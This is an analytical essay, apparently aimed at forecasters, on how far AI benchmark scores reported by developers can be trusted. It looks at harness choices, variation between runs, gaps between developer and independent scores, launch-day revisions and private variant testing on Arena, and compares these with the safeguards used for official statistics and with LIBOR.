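The largest recent effect of a harness was on ARC-AGI-3 scores. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, used a plain "Standard" harness so that every company's model would play under the same conditions.

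OpenAI objected to this harness in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it reported that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had long histories summarised, as it does in its own products, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

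When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses on games that are not public. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" harness that uses the two features OpenAI had asked for. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 rather than $26,000. Across reasoning settings, Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness and were all at least 96.7% with the Provider Adapter.

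Suppose a question written earlier in 2026 had asked whether any AI system would score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year. If it settled on the developer's announcement, it would have resolved yes, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9%. If the rules required the Standard harness, the question would have stayed open, because the best score with that harness was more than 27 points short of 90%. If the rules named only the official leaderboard, the judge would have had to decide which harness counted, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes labeled results from both.

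Yes seems the better answer for a question about "any AI system", because the Provider Adapter harness helps the model remember its own work but doesn't help it with the games. Human players also remember what they were just thinking. However, a forecaster who extrapolated from earlier scores on the Standard harness would have been predicting something else. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it.

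Both scores are above 60%, so lowering the threshold to that level would have solved this problem. Naming an independent source would not have helped, because ARC Prize produced both scores.

News coverage added another error by comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol's score came from a different harness (Standard). The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this comparison itself. Astra's improvement over Sol was about 55 points when both used the Standard harness, compared with 92 points in the mixed comparison.

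### How much a score varies by chance

Even with the same setup, two runs of a test rarely give the same score. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three open models on SWE-bench Verified with two harnesses and two temperature settings, ten times for each combination. The standard deviation between runs, a measure of their typical distance from the average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The best and worst of ten runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart.

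Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. Small rounding differences, which depend on how the hardware divides the work, can change which token is most likely, and everything after that token may then differ. In one example, two runs were identical for 93 tokens, then the model searched a single file in one run and a whole directory in the other. The first run failed, and the second produced a correct fix.

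A simple formula gives a rough limit on this variation. If a model had the same chance p of solving each of n tasks, the standard deviation of its score would be the binomial one:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.84 and n = 500, that is 1.64 points. Real tasks differ in difficulty, however, and a model solves some of them almost every time and others almost never. Those tasks contribute little variation. If v is the variance of the chance of success from task to task, the formula becomes:

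√((p(1 − p) − v) / n)

Since v can't be negative, the binomial formula is an upper bound. Suppose a model always solves 360 of the 500 tasks, never solves 20, and has an even chance on the other 120. It still averages 84%, but the standard deviation falls to 1.1 points. (The bound assumes that success on one task is independent of success on the others within a run. A server fault that affects many tasks at once can break it.)

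Published margins of error are sometimes wider because they are calculated as if the tasks were a sample of all those the benchmark might have contained. The wider margin is relevant when judging how good the model is at software work in general. But only the variation between runs matters when forecasting the score on these 500 tasks, because the tasks will be the same next time.

Small differences are therefore hard to establish. With the median standard deviation, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a tester needs about nine runs of each system to detect a 2-point improvement reliably, and 36 to detect a 1-point one. The 0.6 points that Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to gain from a longer prompt might be due to chance, because if both scores were averages of 25 runs with that standard deviation, their difference would have a standard deviation of about 0.4 points.

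### Why "at least X" leans towards yes

Suppose a question has a threshold of 85%, and a model's runs average 84% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A single run reaches the threshold about 25% of the time, since it must score at least two-thirds of a standard deviation above the average. Five independent runs all miss about 23% of the time, so the best of five reaches 85% about 77% of the time. The table compares this model with one that averages 86%, for which the question should resolve yes.

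| Published figure | Chance of 85% or more if the model averages 84% | Chance if it averages 86% |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 25% | 75% |
| Best of five runs | 77% | 99.9% |
| Average of five runs | 7% | 93% |
| Average of 25 runs | Under 0.1% | Over 99.9% |

With one run, a false yes and a false no are equally likely. Taking the best of five runs makes a false no very unlikely, but makes a false yes the most likely result for the weaker model.

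A question such as "Will any developer report at least 85%?" can produce this effect even if nobody picks out a lucky run, because only the highest reported score matters. If five developers each have a model that averages 84%, and each runs the benchmark once and publishes the result, the chance that at least one reports at least 85% is again 77%. The effect is weaker when one developer is clearly ahead. If one model averages 84% and the other four average 82%, the chance falls to about 32%.

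These figures probably overstate the role of chance for the strongest models. A standard deviation of 1.5 points is close to the upper bound for a model at 84%, and the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested all averaged below 65%. With a standard deviation of 1.1 points, one run would reach the threshold about 18% of the time and the best of five about 63%. The leading developers have also often averaged several runs on SWE-bench Verified, which reduces the problem considerably.

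Averaging runs doesn't help with the other choices, because a favourable harness or a generous memory limit raises the score on every run. Developers make these choices separately, and a question about the highest reported score will tend to reflect whichever combination worked best.

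## Are developers' reported scores higher than independent ones?

If developers tend to publish results from whichever settings worked best, outsiders who run the same benchmark should usually get lower scores. On one well-known science test, outsiders get almost the same scores as developers. On hard mathematics and long programming tasks, outsiders' scores have sometimes been much lower, and in two cases they were less than half the developer's.

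### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

The best evidence in developers' favour comes from Epoch AI. It took the strongest model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the developer's published score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, with the result of its own runs.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
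| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch divided each difference by the standard error of Epoch's own score, which measures how far that score might be off by chance. A ratio above about 2 or below about -2 would have counted as significant, but all the ratios were between -1 and 1. Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

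The test could only have caught large exaggerations. A gap had to exceed roughly 4 points for Grok 4 and 6 points for Claude Opus 4.1 to count as significant, so the test would probably have missed a developer adding 3 points to its score. The Mistral figure doesn't really belong in the comparison, because Mistral had not published a GPQA score and Epoch used an outside evaluator's result that the company had endorsed.

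Across the other seven models, the developers' scores are on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch's, with a standard error of about 1.0, so the true average excess could plausibly be anything from −1 to 3 points. Six of the seven differences are positive, which would happen about 6% of the time if positive and negative differences were equally likely. Epoch did not publish these figures, which come from simple arithmetic on its table.

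Epoch's standard errors may also be too large for this comparison. Epoch runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond. Averaging 16 runs should give GPT-5's score a standard error of at most 0.6 points, but the table gives 2.2. The larger figure presumably also includes uncertainty from the choice of questions, which doesn't matter here because developers used the same 198.

The number of runs behind each developer's score matters more. If each developer ran the test only once, the standard error of the average excess could still be about 1.1 points. If each averaged eight runs, the standard error would be at most 0.5 points, and an average excess of 1.1 points would be hard to attribute to chance.

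An excess of this size could arise without dishonesty. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, a developer that runs the test twice and publishes the better result will, on average, overstate its mean score by 1.1 points.

The table has only one model per developer, so it leaves out a larger gap on the same test. Anthropic reported 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch believes the settings differed but can't say how, because testers often don't report the prompt and temperature they used.

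Passing the test on GPQA also doesn't show that a developer reports its other scores fairly. In 2025, Meta denied reports that it had boosted Llama 4's results by testing an internal version instead of the released one. Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the benchmark results, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026). Yet Llama 4 Maverick's difference in Epoch's table, though the largest positive one, is only 2.8 points, well within the range that Epoch attributes to chance.

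Comparing a developer's score with an independent one can't detect memorised answers either, because both scores will be too high if the model saw the questions during training. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 partly because of this problem, which it described in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

### A hundred thousand published results

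By June 2026, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covered 101,955 reported results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The scores came from *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared database that combines results from leaderboards, papers and testing software.

Their data show that comparisons like Epoch's are rarely possible, since 98.2% of 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark have a score from only one party. The true share is probably somewhat lower because the database doesn't include every published result. That one party is often not the developer. OpenAI, for instance, supplied only 27 of the 213 results for GPT-5. But the developer is the only source for 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks, in which a model works through a task over many steps, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Forecasting questions are often about agentic benchmarks, such as SWE-bench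 Verified and OSWorld.

When several parties had reported a score, Reuel and colleagues checked whether the highest and lowest differed by more than 5% of the scale, or 5 points on a test scored from 0 to 100. They give two different figures for the share of cases that exceeded this threshold, 7.2% and 51.9%.

The two percentages have different denominators. The first is a share of the roughly 900 model-benchmark combinations with more than one reporter. The second covers only the 181 "metric groups" in which more than one organisation had scored the same model on the same benchmark using the same measure, and 94 of those exceeded the threshold. Most of the 900 combinations apparently had no two scores that could be compared this way, so they count as agreeing by default, which lowers the first percentage. The 51.9% is more relevant to a judge who already has two comparable scores.

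Both percentages are based on the difference between the highest and lowest scores, whoever reported them, so they don't measure exaggeration. A developer that understated its model's score would count as diverging too. Some of the widest gaps are between scores from organisations that didn't develop the model. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. For GPT-5 on the mathematics test MATH-500, the highest score, 98.9%, came from Artificial Analysis, an outside company that runs its own tests of AI models. The lowest, 84.7%, was on the website LLM Stats.

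The 5-point threshold also doesn't account for chance, which matters on small tests. Some disagreements may be mistakes in the data, because the software that combines the sources can confuse benchmarks with similar names.

But Reuel and colleagues also found that developers' entries gave less detail about test settings than outsiders' entries did. For 180 combinations with results from both a developer and an outsider, the outsiders' entries contained on average 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat a test, such as temperature and maximum answer length, while the developers' entries contained none. Developers may have published more detail elsewhere, as Anthropic does in its system cards. Still, a judge who found two conflicting scores in this database could rarely tell from the entries why they differed.

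### o3 and o3-mini on FrontierMath

The best-known disagreements are about FrontierMath scores. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems. Epoch published its own result of about 10% on April 18, 2025, shortly after o3's public release. The gap was wider for o3-mini, a smaller model. OpenAI reported more than 32% in January 2025, and Epoch found about 11%.

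Gaps of 15 and 21 points on a test with hundreds of problems are far too large to be due to chance. The o3 gap has three main explanations, which could all be partly right.

**A different model.** OpenAI had tested a pre-release version of o3 in December, as Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, points out. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives some idea of how much that could matter, because ARC Prize tested both versions on its ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The preview scored 76% with limited computation and 88% with much more. The released model scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. (At the high setting it answered only 37 of the 100 tasks, so ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard.)

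OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the two models were different and that the released one had less compute. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but had not trained the released model on it directly. The drop on FrontierMath may not have been as large, since the ARC puzzles may have been a special case. But ARC Prize's scores for the preview were independent, and they were still a poor guide to the model that customers got in April. An independent test of the preview on FrontierMath could have misled people in the same way.

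Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said that o3 scored over 25% with "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used a great deal of computation while answering. Dataconomy (2025) reports that OpenAI had also published a lower-bound score, which Epoch noted was in line with its own 10%. On this account, the two organisations roughly agreed on what o3 could do with less computation, but the headlines gave the higher figure.

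The size of the gap also depends on which independent score is used. OpenAI's figure for o3 was only about 6 points above Epoch's highest score for the model, which was 18.7%.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says that OpenAI might have used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290. This difference can't explain the whole gap between their scores. A model that solves 25% of 180 problems has solved 45. If the larger set includes all 45, the model would score at least 15.5% on it, even if it failed every added problem. If Epoch had since made ten of the 45 public and left them out of its test, the score would still be at least 12%. If the added problems were about as hard as the old ones, the change of set would explain almost none of the gap.

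The first explanation is weaker for o3-mini because OpenAI released the model on the day it published the score, although it could still have tested a stronger internal version. OpenAI (2025) called the result provisional. It had set the model to high reasoning effort, prompted it to use Python, and counted only first attempts. Python alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since Epoch's harness also lets models run Python code. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computation or a different set of problems, but said it did not fully know OpenAI's methods.

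OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved more than 28% of the hardest problems in the set, close to its overall score of 32%. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that this doesn't fit with Epoch's results, where the success rate was higher on the easiest tier than on the other two. OpenAI's harness may have helped most on hard problems, or its problem set may have been different, but outsiders can't tell which.

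The Decoder reports that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3. Some people suspected that this gave it an unfair advantage. However, the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch's scores is not evidence of memorisation, because released models trained on the answers should have done well in Epoch's tests too.

Epoch's figures had flaws too. In November 2025 Epoch AI began letting models use ten times as much text on each problem, because they were increasingly reaching the limit. In June 2026 it released a new version of the benchmark that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. These errors would have affected both OpenAI's scores and Epoch's, so they can't explain much of the gap, but they make both sets of scores less reliable.

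Suppose a forecasting question had asked whether any AI would solve 20% of FrontierMath by the end of 2024. OpenAI's announcement would have settled it as a yes, and Epoch's result would have come more than three months too late to change the answer. Epoch's result also would not have shown that the answer was wrong, because Epoch tested a different model.

### Programming tasks

OpenAI reported a score of 76.3% for GPT-5.1 on SWE-bench Verified, while Epoch AI measured 68%, according to gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Epoch measured 74% for the newer GPT-5.2, which the blog describes as closer to OpenAI's number. A gap of 8 points on nearly 500 tasks is unlikely to be due to chance, but a difference in harness could easily explain it, since changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points.

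OpenAI published three widely different scores for o3-mini on SWE-bench Verified when it announced the model. Its chart showed 48.9%. The text below the chart gave 39% with Agentless, a harness that anyone can download, and 61% with an internal harness designed to get the most out of the model. An outsider who got 39% with Agentless would have matched OpenAI's lowest score and been 22 points below its highest.

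The gap can disappear when outsiders use the developer's own harness. The Center for AI Safety reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it checked its set-up by reproducing OpenAI's results for GPT-5.4 with Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI now recommends SWE-Bench Pro instead of SWE-bench Verified. The check covers only one model, but it is the most direct evidence that a developer's score on an agentic test can be accurate under the conditions the developer used.

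This kind of check requires a public harness, so nobody outside OpenAI could have repeated the 61% for o3-mini in the same way. The test also takes a lot of computing, as Vals AI, a company that publishes independent scores, points out. Vals gives every model the same minimal harness, with a command line as the only tool, so its scores may well be lower than developers' own.

### When the independent score is too low

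Connection faults can make an independent score too low, so a developer's higher score is not necessarily exaggerated.

When Epoch tested Grok 4 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath in July 2025, network errors and timeouts affected 8 of the 48 problems. Epoch was in a hurry to publish, so it sent those problems straight to the grader, which generally marked them wrong. Grok 4's official score was 2%, or one problem solved. If it had solved all eight affected problems, it would have scored about 19%. That is very unlikely given how it did on the other 40, but the 2-point margin of error in Epoch's table did not cover this possibility.

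The effect is usually much smaller. Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on Epoch AI's main set of 290 problems. Epoch counted ten of those problems as wrong because the connection kept failing after at least ten retries. Leaving them out would raise the score by a little over 1 point, about the same as the average gap on GPQA Diamond. So a gap of that size between a developer's score and an outsider's could come from either one's testing.

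### Scores that changed on launch day

A score that a developer publishes may change before anyone can compare it with another. Forlini looked at archived copies of OpenAI's September 3, 2026 launch post for GPT-6 Astra. At 2:23 p.m., the post listed a score of 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. By 5:17 p.m. that score had fallen to 78%, and the next day it was 83%. Astra's score stayed at 97.6%, so its lead over Claude went from about 10 points to about 20 and then to about 15.

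Astra's reported hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, changed from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained to Forlini that OpenAI had given barely any details of the test, not even the number of questions. Because the test is internal, no outsider could work out which figure was right.

Not all the changes favoured OpenAI. It raised the scores of two Anthropic models on a medical benchmark. A pre-launch draft for journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, less than the 99.9% that ARC Prize measured with its more generous harness. OpenAI told Forlini that most scores vary by a few points depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the run, and that it had made the changes to give its best estimates.

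According to a note in the post, the scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning that OpenAI tests a model at several reasoning settings and publishes the highest score. This favours lucky runs, so an outsider who tests the same model at a single setting should expect a slightly lower score even if neither party makes a mistake.

### Which scores can stand in for an independent test

The large gaps are probably less typical than they seem, because the press is more likely to report a 15-point disagreement than two matching scores. But Epoch's reassuring comparison used a multiple-choice test, where large gaps are less likely because the questions need no tools and leave the tester fewer decisions to make.

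For short-answer tests like GPQA Diamond, a developer's score is usually a fair substitute for an independent one if the model is publicly available and the developer did not pick the best of many answers. A question writer could reasonably treat the two as equivalent when the score is more than about 3 points from the threshold. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two scores differed by 10 points, so it still makes sense to check the prompt and settings if they are available.

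On agentic tests, a developer's score is evidence of what the model can do with the developer's own software. The score may therefore be the right measure for a question about "any AI system", but it is a poor substitute for a score on a standard harness, which could well differ by 8 to 10 points. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.1 would have passed any threshold from 69% to 76% by OpenAI's score and failed it by Epoch's.

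Using a developer's score in place of an independent one is least safe when the developer announces a result for a model that nobody else can use yet, especially if the test used far more computation than customers will be able to use. The score may still be accurate for the model the developer tested, as it probably was for o3. But a question about what the *released* model can do should be settled only after the release, even if an independent tester produced the earlier score.

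## How do a developer's reasons for publishing differ from a statistical agency's?

Forecasters regularly settle questions about unemployment and inflation on government figures. Governments care a great deal about how those figures look, but few forecasters object to using them, largely because strict rules separate the people who produce the figures from the people who gain or lose by them. AI developers work under very few such rules, and the employees who test a model often own shares in the company that sells it.

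### How agencies protect an official statistic

The UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014) lists ten principles that the UN's Statistical Commission first adopted in 1994. Under these principles, agencies should choose their methods on strictly professional grounds and publish their sources and methods, and they may publicly correct people who misuse their figures. The preamble calls professional independence crucial and asks for legal guarantees. But General Assembly resolutions don't bind governments, so agencies' protection depends on national rules.

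In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, writes many of these rules. OMB's *Statistical Policy Directive No. 1* (2014) covers the general duties of statistical agencies. Directive No. 3 covers about three dozen economic indicators that can move markets. OMB traces that directive to 1971, when critics attacked the Nixon administration for how it publicly described new unemployment figures.

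OMB's *Update of Statistical Policy Directive No. 3* (2024) sets the current rules. In its last report of each year, a statistical agency must give the date and time of every report in the coming year. It can change a date only in special, unforeseen circumstances, and must explain why. Of more than 3,700 releases over ten years, OMB knows of five that were unexpectedly late by 30 minutes or more, and the longest delay was two hours.

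An agency that wants to change the method behind a monthly figure must announce the change at least three reports in advance. It must also label figures as preliminary or revised. If its preliminary figures are consistently too high or too low, it must correct the bias. Every three years it sends OMB an evaluation of each indicator, including the size and direction of all revisions.

Very few people see a statistical agency's figure early. The president receives it through the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, typically the afternoon before release. Anyone else given an advance copy under embargo gets it at most 30 minutes ahead. After publication, government employees outside the agency must wait 30 minutes before commenting, so that the public sees the figure before the government's interpretation.

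These rules make it hard for anyone to choose the method or release date after learning whether the result is welcome, though they don't guarantee an accurate number.

### What went wrong in 2025

The president can still dismiss the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Donald Trump fired Erika McEntarfer from that job on August 1, 2025, after the agency reported weak job numbers for July and the month before (Axios, *Trump fires labor statistics chief after weak jobs report*, 2025). He called the report "rigged" but gave no evidence (Camino Gonzalez, *Trump fires labor data chief over disappointing jobs report*, 2025). Economists who had served under both parties quickly defended her and the agency (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Fires Labor Statistics Head, Prompting Concerns About Data*, 2025).

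The dismissal gave every future commissioner a personal reason to worry about an unwelcome result, which the rules are supposed to prevent. It didn't alter the published figures, and it isn't evidence that anyone tampered with later ones. A longtime BLS official took over as acting head.

OMB can also loosen its own rules. Until 2024, government employees had to wait an hour before commenting on a new figure. OMB cut the wait to 30 minutes, although none of the 12 public comments it received supported the change. It argued that markets absorb at least some of the news within seconds and that news stories typically appear well within half an hour.

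The federal government shut down from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics could not collect October's prices afterward. It published no consumer price index or unemployment rate for that month.

The US Treasury sells bonds whose payments rise with that index, so it needed an October figure anyway. The terms of the bonds already included a formula for a missing month:

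missing month = last month × (last month ÷ same month a year earlier)^(1/12)

The bonds' fallback formula assumes that prices rose in October at the average monthly rate of the past year. September's index was 324.800, compared with 315.301 a year before, so the formula gives 325.604 for October, and the bonds settled on that number. An independent agency can therefore leave a gap, as OpenAI did when it dropped its persuasion category, but the bondholders had agreed in advance on how to fill it.

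### What developers decide for themselves

| Decision | US economic indicator | Developer's benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| What to publish | The same series each time | The developer chooses which benchmarks to include |
| When | On a date announced in advance | Usually when the model launches |
| Change of method | Announced several reports ahead | Often disclosed along with the new score |
| Comparison | Earlier figures in the same series | Competitors and settings that the developer selects |
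| Unwelcome result | The agency has to publish it | The developer can leave it out |
| Correction | Labelled and explained | Up to the developer |
| Who knows early | A few people, mostly for minutes or hours | Staff, and sometimes outside testers and journalists |
| Interest in the value | None for the agency, though politicians have one | Sales, investment and regulation |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers, because nobody pays them to produce a public statistic and most have no general duty to run a particular benchmark. Their figures also have one advantage over official ones, since outsiders can rerun a public benchmark on a public model, but nobody can repeat last month's survey of employers. A statistical agency needs strict rules partly because the public has no other way to check its work.

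A developer's choice of which benchmarks to publish matters less to forecasters than to customers. A customer who sees ten flattering benchmarks in a launch post doesn't know how many unflattering ones the developer left out. A forecasting question names its benchmark in advance, so the developer can't swap in an easier one. The developer can still stop reporting that benchmark, and it has the most reason to when the result is poor.

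### Pressure to report more, and to report less

Developers mostly face pressure to report high benchmark scores. Customers compare models before they buy. Investors often can't judge a model for themselves, so they may rely on its place in a well-known ranking. A company about to sell shares to the public has an even stronger reason to want good figures.

A developer's reasons for publishing can affect its scores even if nobody lies. A team that gets a disappointing score will probably look for a fault in the harness and run the test again, but it may not look so hard after a pleasing one. If this happens on many tests, the published scores will on average be too high, even if every repair to the harness was justified.

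A high score on a test of dangerous skills can be inconvenient for a developer. Under some developers' safety policies, a model that reaches a certain level of ability needs stronger safeguards, which cost money and may delay its release. Training compute figures can be inconvenient too, since a figure above a legal threshold brings extra duties and competitors can learn something about how the company built the model from an exact figure. A developer in this position can publish nothing, which carries much less risk than publishing a false number.

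Developers sometimes publish high scores despite these pressures, as Anthropic did with Cybench. A company may want to show that it takes a risk seriously, or to attract customers who defend computer networks and may want a model that is good at finding weaknesses.

The error a forecaster should worry about therefore depends on the question. On a coding benchmark, the main danger is that the developer wrongly reports a pass. On a question about hacking skill or training compute, the more likely error is that the developer passes the threshold and doesn't report it.

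Concern for their reputations and the ease of rechecking scores discourage developers from exaggerating. These restraints work best against large exaggerations, which developers need least. If a developer claimed 90% for a public model that really scores 60%, outsiders would probably notice within days. A small advantage is much safer to claim, because outsiders can't easily distinguish it from chance variation or the effect of a different test harness.

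Consumer law works better against false claims than against selective ones. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission said independent testing found the tool was 53% accurate on general text. A regulator can disprove a claim like that, but it would have far more trouble with a company that truthfully reports the score from its best harness and describes the harness in a footnote.

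Securities law forbids materially false or misleading statements in connection with the sale of shares, including shares in private companies. A developer selling shares has more to gain from a good score, but also faces a greater penalty for a false one. That penalty probably deters developers from inventing scores more than it deters them from choosing favourable test settings.

### Private testing on Arena

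The best-documented dispute over selective publication concerns Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena), a leaderboard that no developer runs. Visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of rating players from match results. A model with a 100-point lead over another should beat it about 64% of the time, not counting ties.

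In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on 2 million Arena matches. They found that Arena let developers test several unreleased versions of a model under false names and then publish a score only for the version they released. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, or 43 counting those on Arena's separate image leaderboard, and Google tested ten. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic labs and concluded that only some developers knew they could do this.

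"The Leaderboard Illusion" discloses that several of its authors work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard it studies, and that Cohere submitted private variants for the paper's experiments.

In one experiment, two copies of the same model submitted under different names scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. In another, two versions of a larger model, each slightly better on different benchmarks, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

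Arena replied that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the 17-point difference was due to chance. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that can see several scores before deciding which model to release can benefit from chance.

How much it benefits depends on the number of votes. If most matches are fairly even, the standard error of a score after n votes is roughly 347/√n points, ignoring uncertainty about the opponents. That is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. If a developer tests several equally good variants and picks the one with the highest score, that score will on average be too high by this much:

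| Variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants and 3,000 votes, which is close to the table's figures. Singh and colleagues' simulation produced much larger gains, but they report them inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. A gain of 100 points from ten variants would require scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points. Chance alone can't produce that much spread after 1,000 votes, so the variants would have to differ a lot in quality. Arena points out that the spread in the simulation was chosen arbitrarily.

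The advantage from luck also shrinks as people vote on the released model. Suppose a developer picks the best of 27 equally good variants after 1,000 votes each, and Arena keeps those votes. The score starts about 22 points too high. After 2,000 new votes the excess falls to about 7 points, and after 9,000 it is about 2. A question that settles a few days after a launch is therefore at much greater risk of settling on an inflated score than one that settles months later.

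When the variants really differ, Arena's visitors usually prefer the highest-scoring one. Arena approves of developers choosing that variant, because it thinks a benchmark should help them find their best model. But the chosen model may simply be better at winning votes, as Meta's Llama 4 entry was. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customised to appeal to human voters. Arena then added the version that Meta had released to the public.

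Training on Arena's data can have a similar effect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI model as its judge, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would gain as much on the live leaderboard.

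Arena also denied that it had a secret policy. It had published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, and said any developer could submit as many variants as Arena had room for. Since January 2025, it had tested more pre-release models for Cohere than for OpenAI or xAI. In an earlier reply, Arena stressed that it publishes only the score of the model the developer releases. Willison found this reply disappointing because it did not address the main complaint, that a developer could test dozens of models, choose the one that scored best and keep the other scores private.

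Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once. Arena did neither in its policies of September 2025 (LMArena, 2025) and April 2026 (*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, 2026). Under its current rules (*Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*), developers can still test multiple variants, see the results privately and withdraw a variant during testing. But they can't stop the test of a model that is already public, and Arena now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has enough new votes.

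This seems a reasonable way to correct for luck, provided a question's rules exclude preliminary scores. But outsiders still don't learn how many variants a developer tried. A statistical agency would break its own rules if it compiled 27 versions of the unemployment rate and published the lowest, even if it had calculated all 27 correctly.

### LIBOR

Selective reporting becomes more serious when the people who supply a number also hold contracts that depend on it. The best-known case is LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate. Every working day, each bank on a panel of large banks reported the interest rate at which it thought it could borrow from other banks. The organisers dropped the highest quarter and the lowest quarter of the answers and averaged the rest. Loans and other contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars were tied to that average.

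Traders at some of these banks held contracts that paid more if LIBOR was slightly higher or lower, and they asked the colleagues who submitted the rates to adjust them. The effect on any one day could be tiny. On a panel of 16 banks, eight answers remained after the trimming, so a bank whose answer was among them could move the average by an eighth of any change it made. If it raised its answer by 0.01 percentage points, LIBOR rose by 0.00125 points, which is worth about $31,000 on $10 billion of three-month contracts.

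Some banks misreported their rates to protect their reputations as well as to gain on contracts. During the financial crisis, a bank that reported a high borrowing rate looked as if other banks didn't trust it, so some reported rates that were too low. In 2012 Barclays agreed to pay American and British authorities about $450 million over both kinds of misreporting, and other banks later paid larger penalties.

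In 2013 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's financial market regulators, published 19 principles for financial benchmarks. Under these principles, whoever runs a benchmark should control conflicts of interest, publish the method, consult users before changing it, and keep records that an auditor can check. The benchmark should be based on real transactions where possible, and those who submit data should follow a code of conduct. The main dollar version of LIBOR, an interest rate benchmark, ended in 2023, and most new contracts moved to a rate calculated from actual overnight loans.

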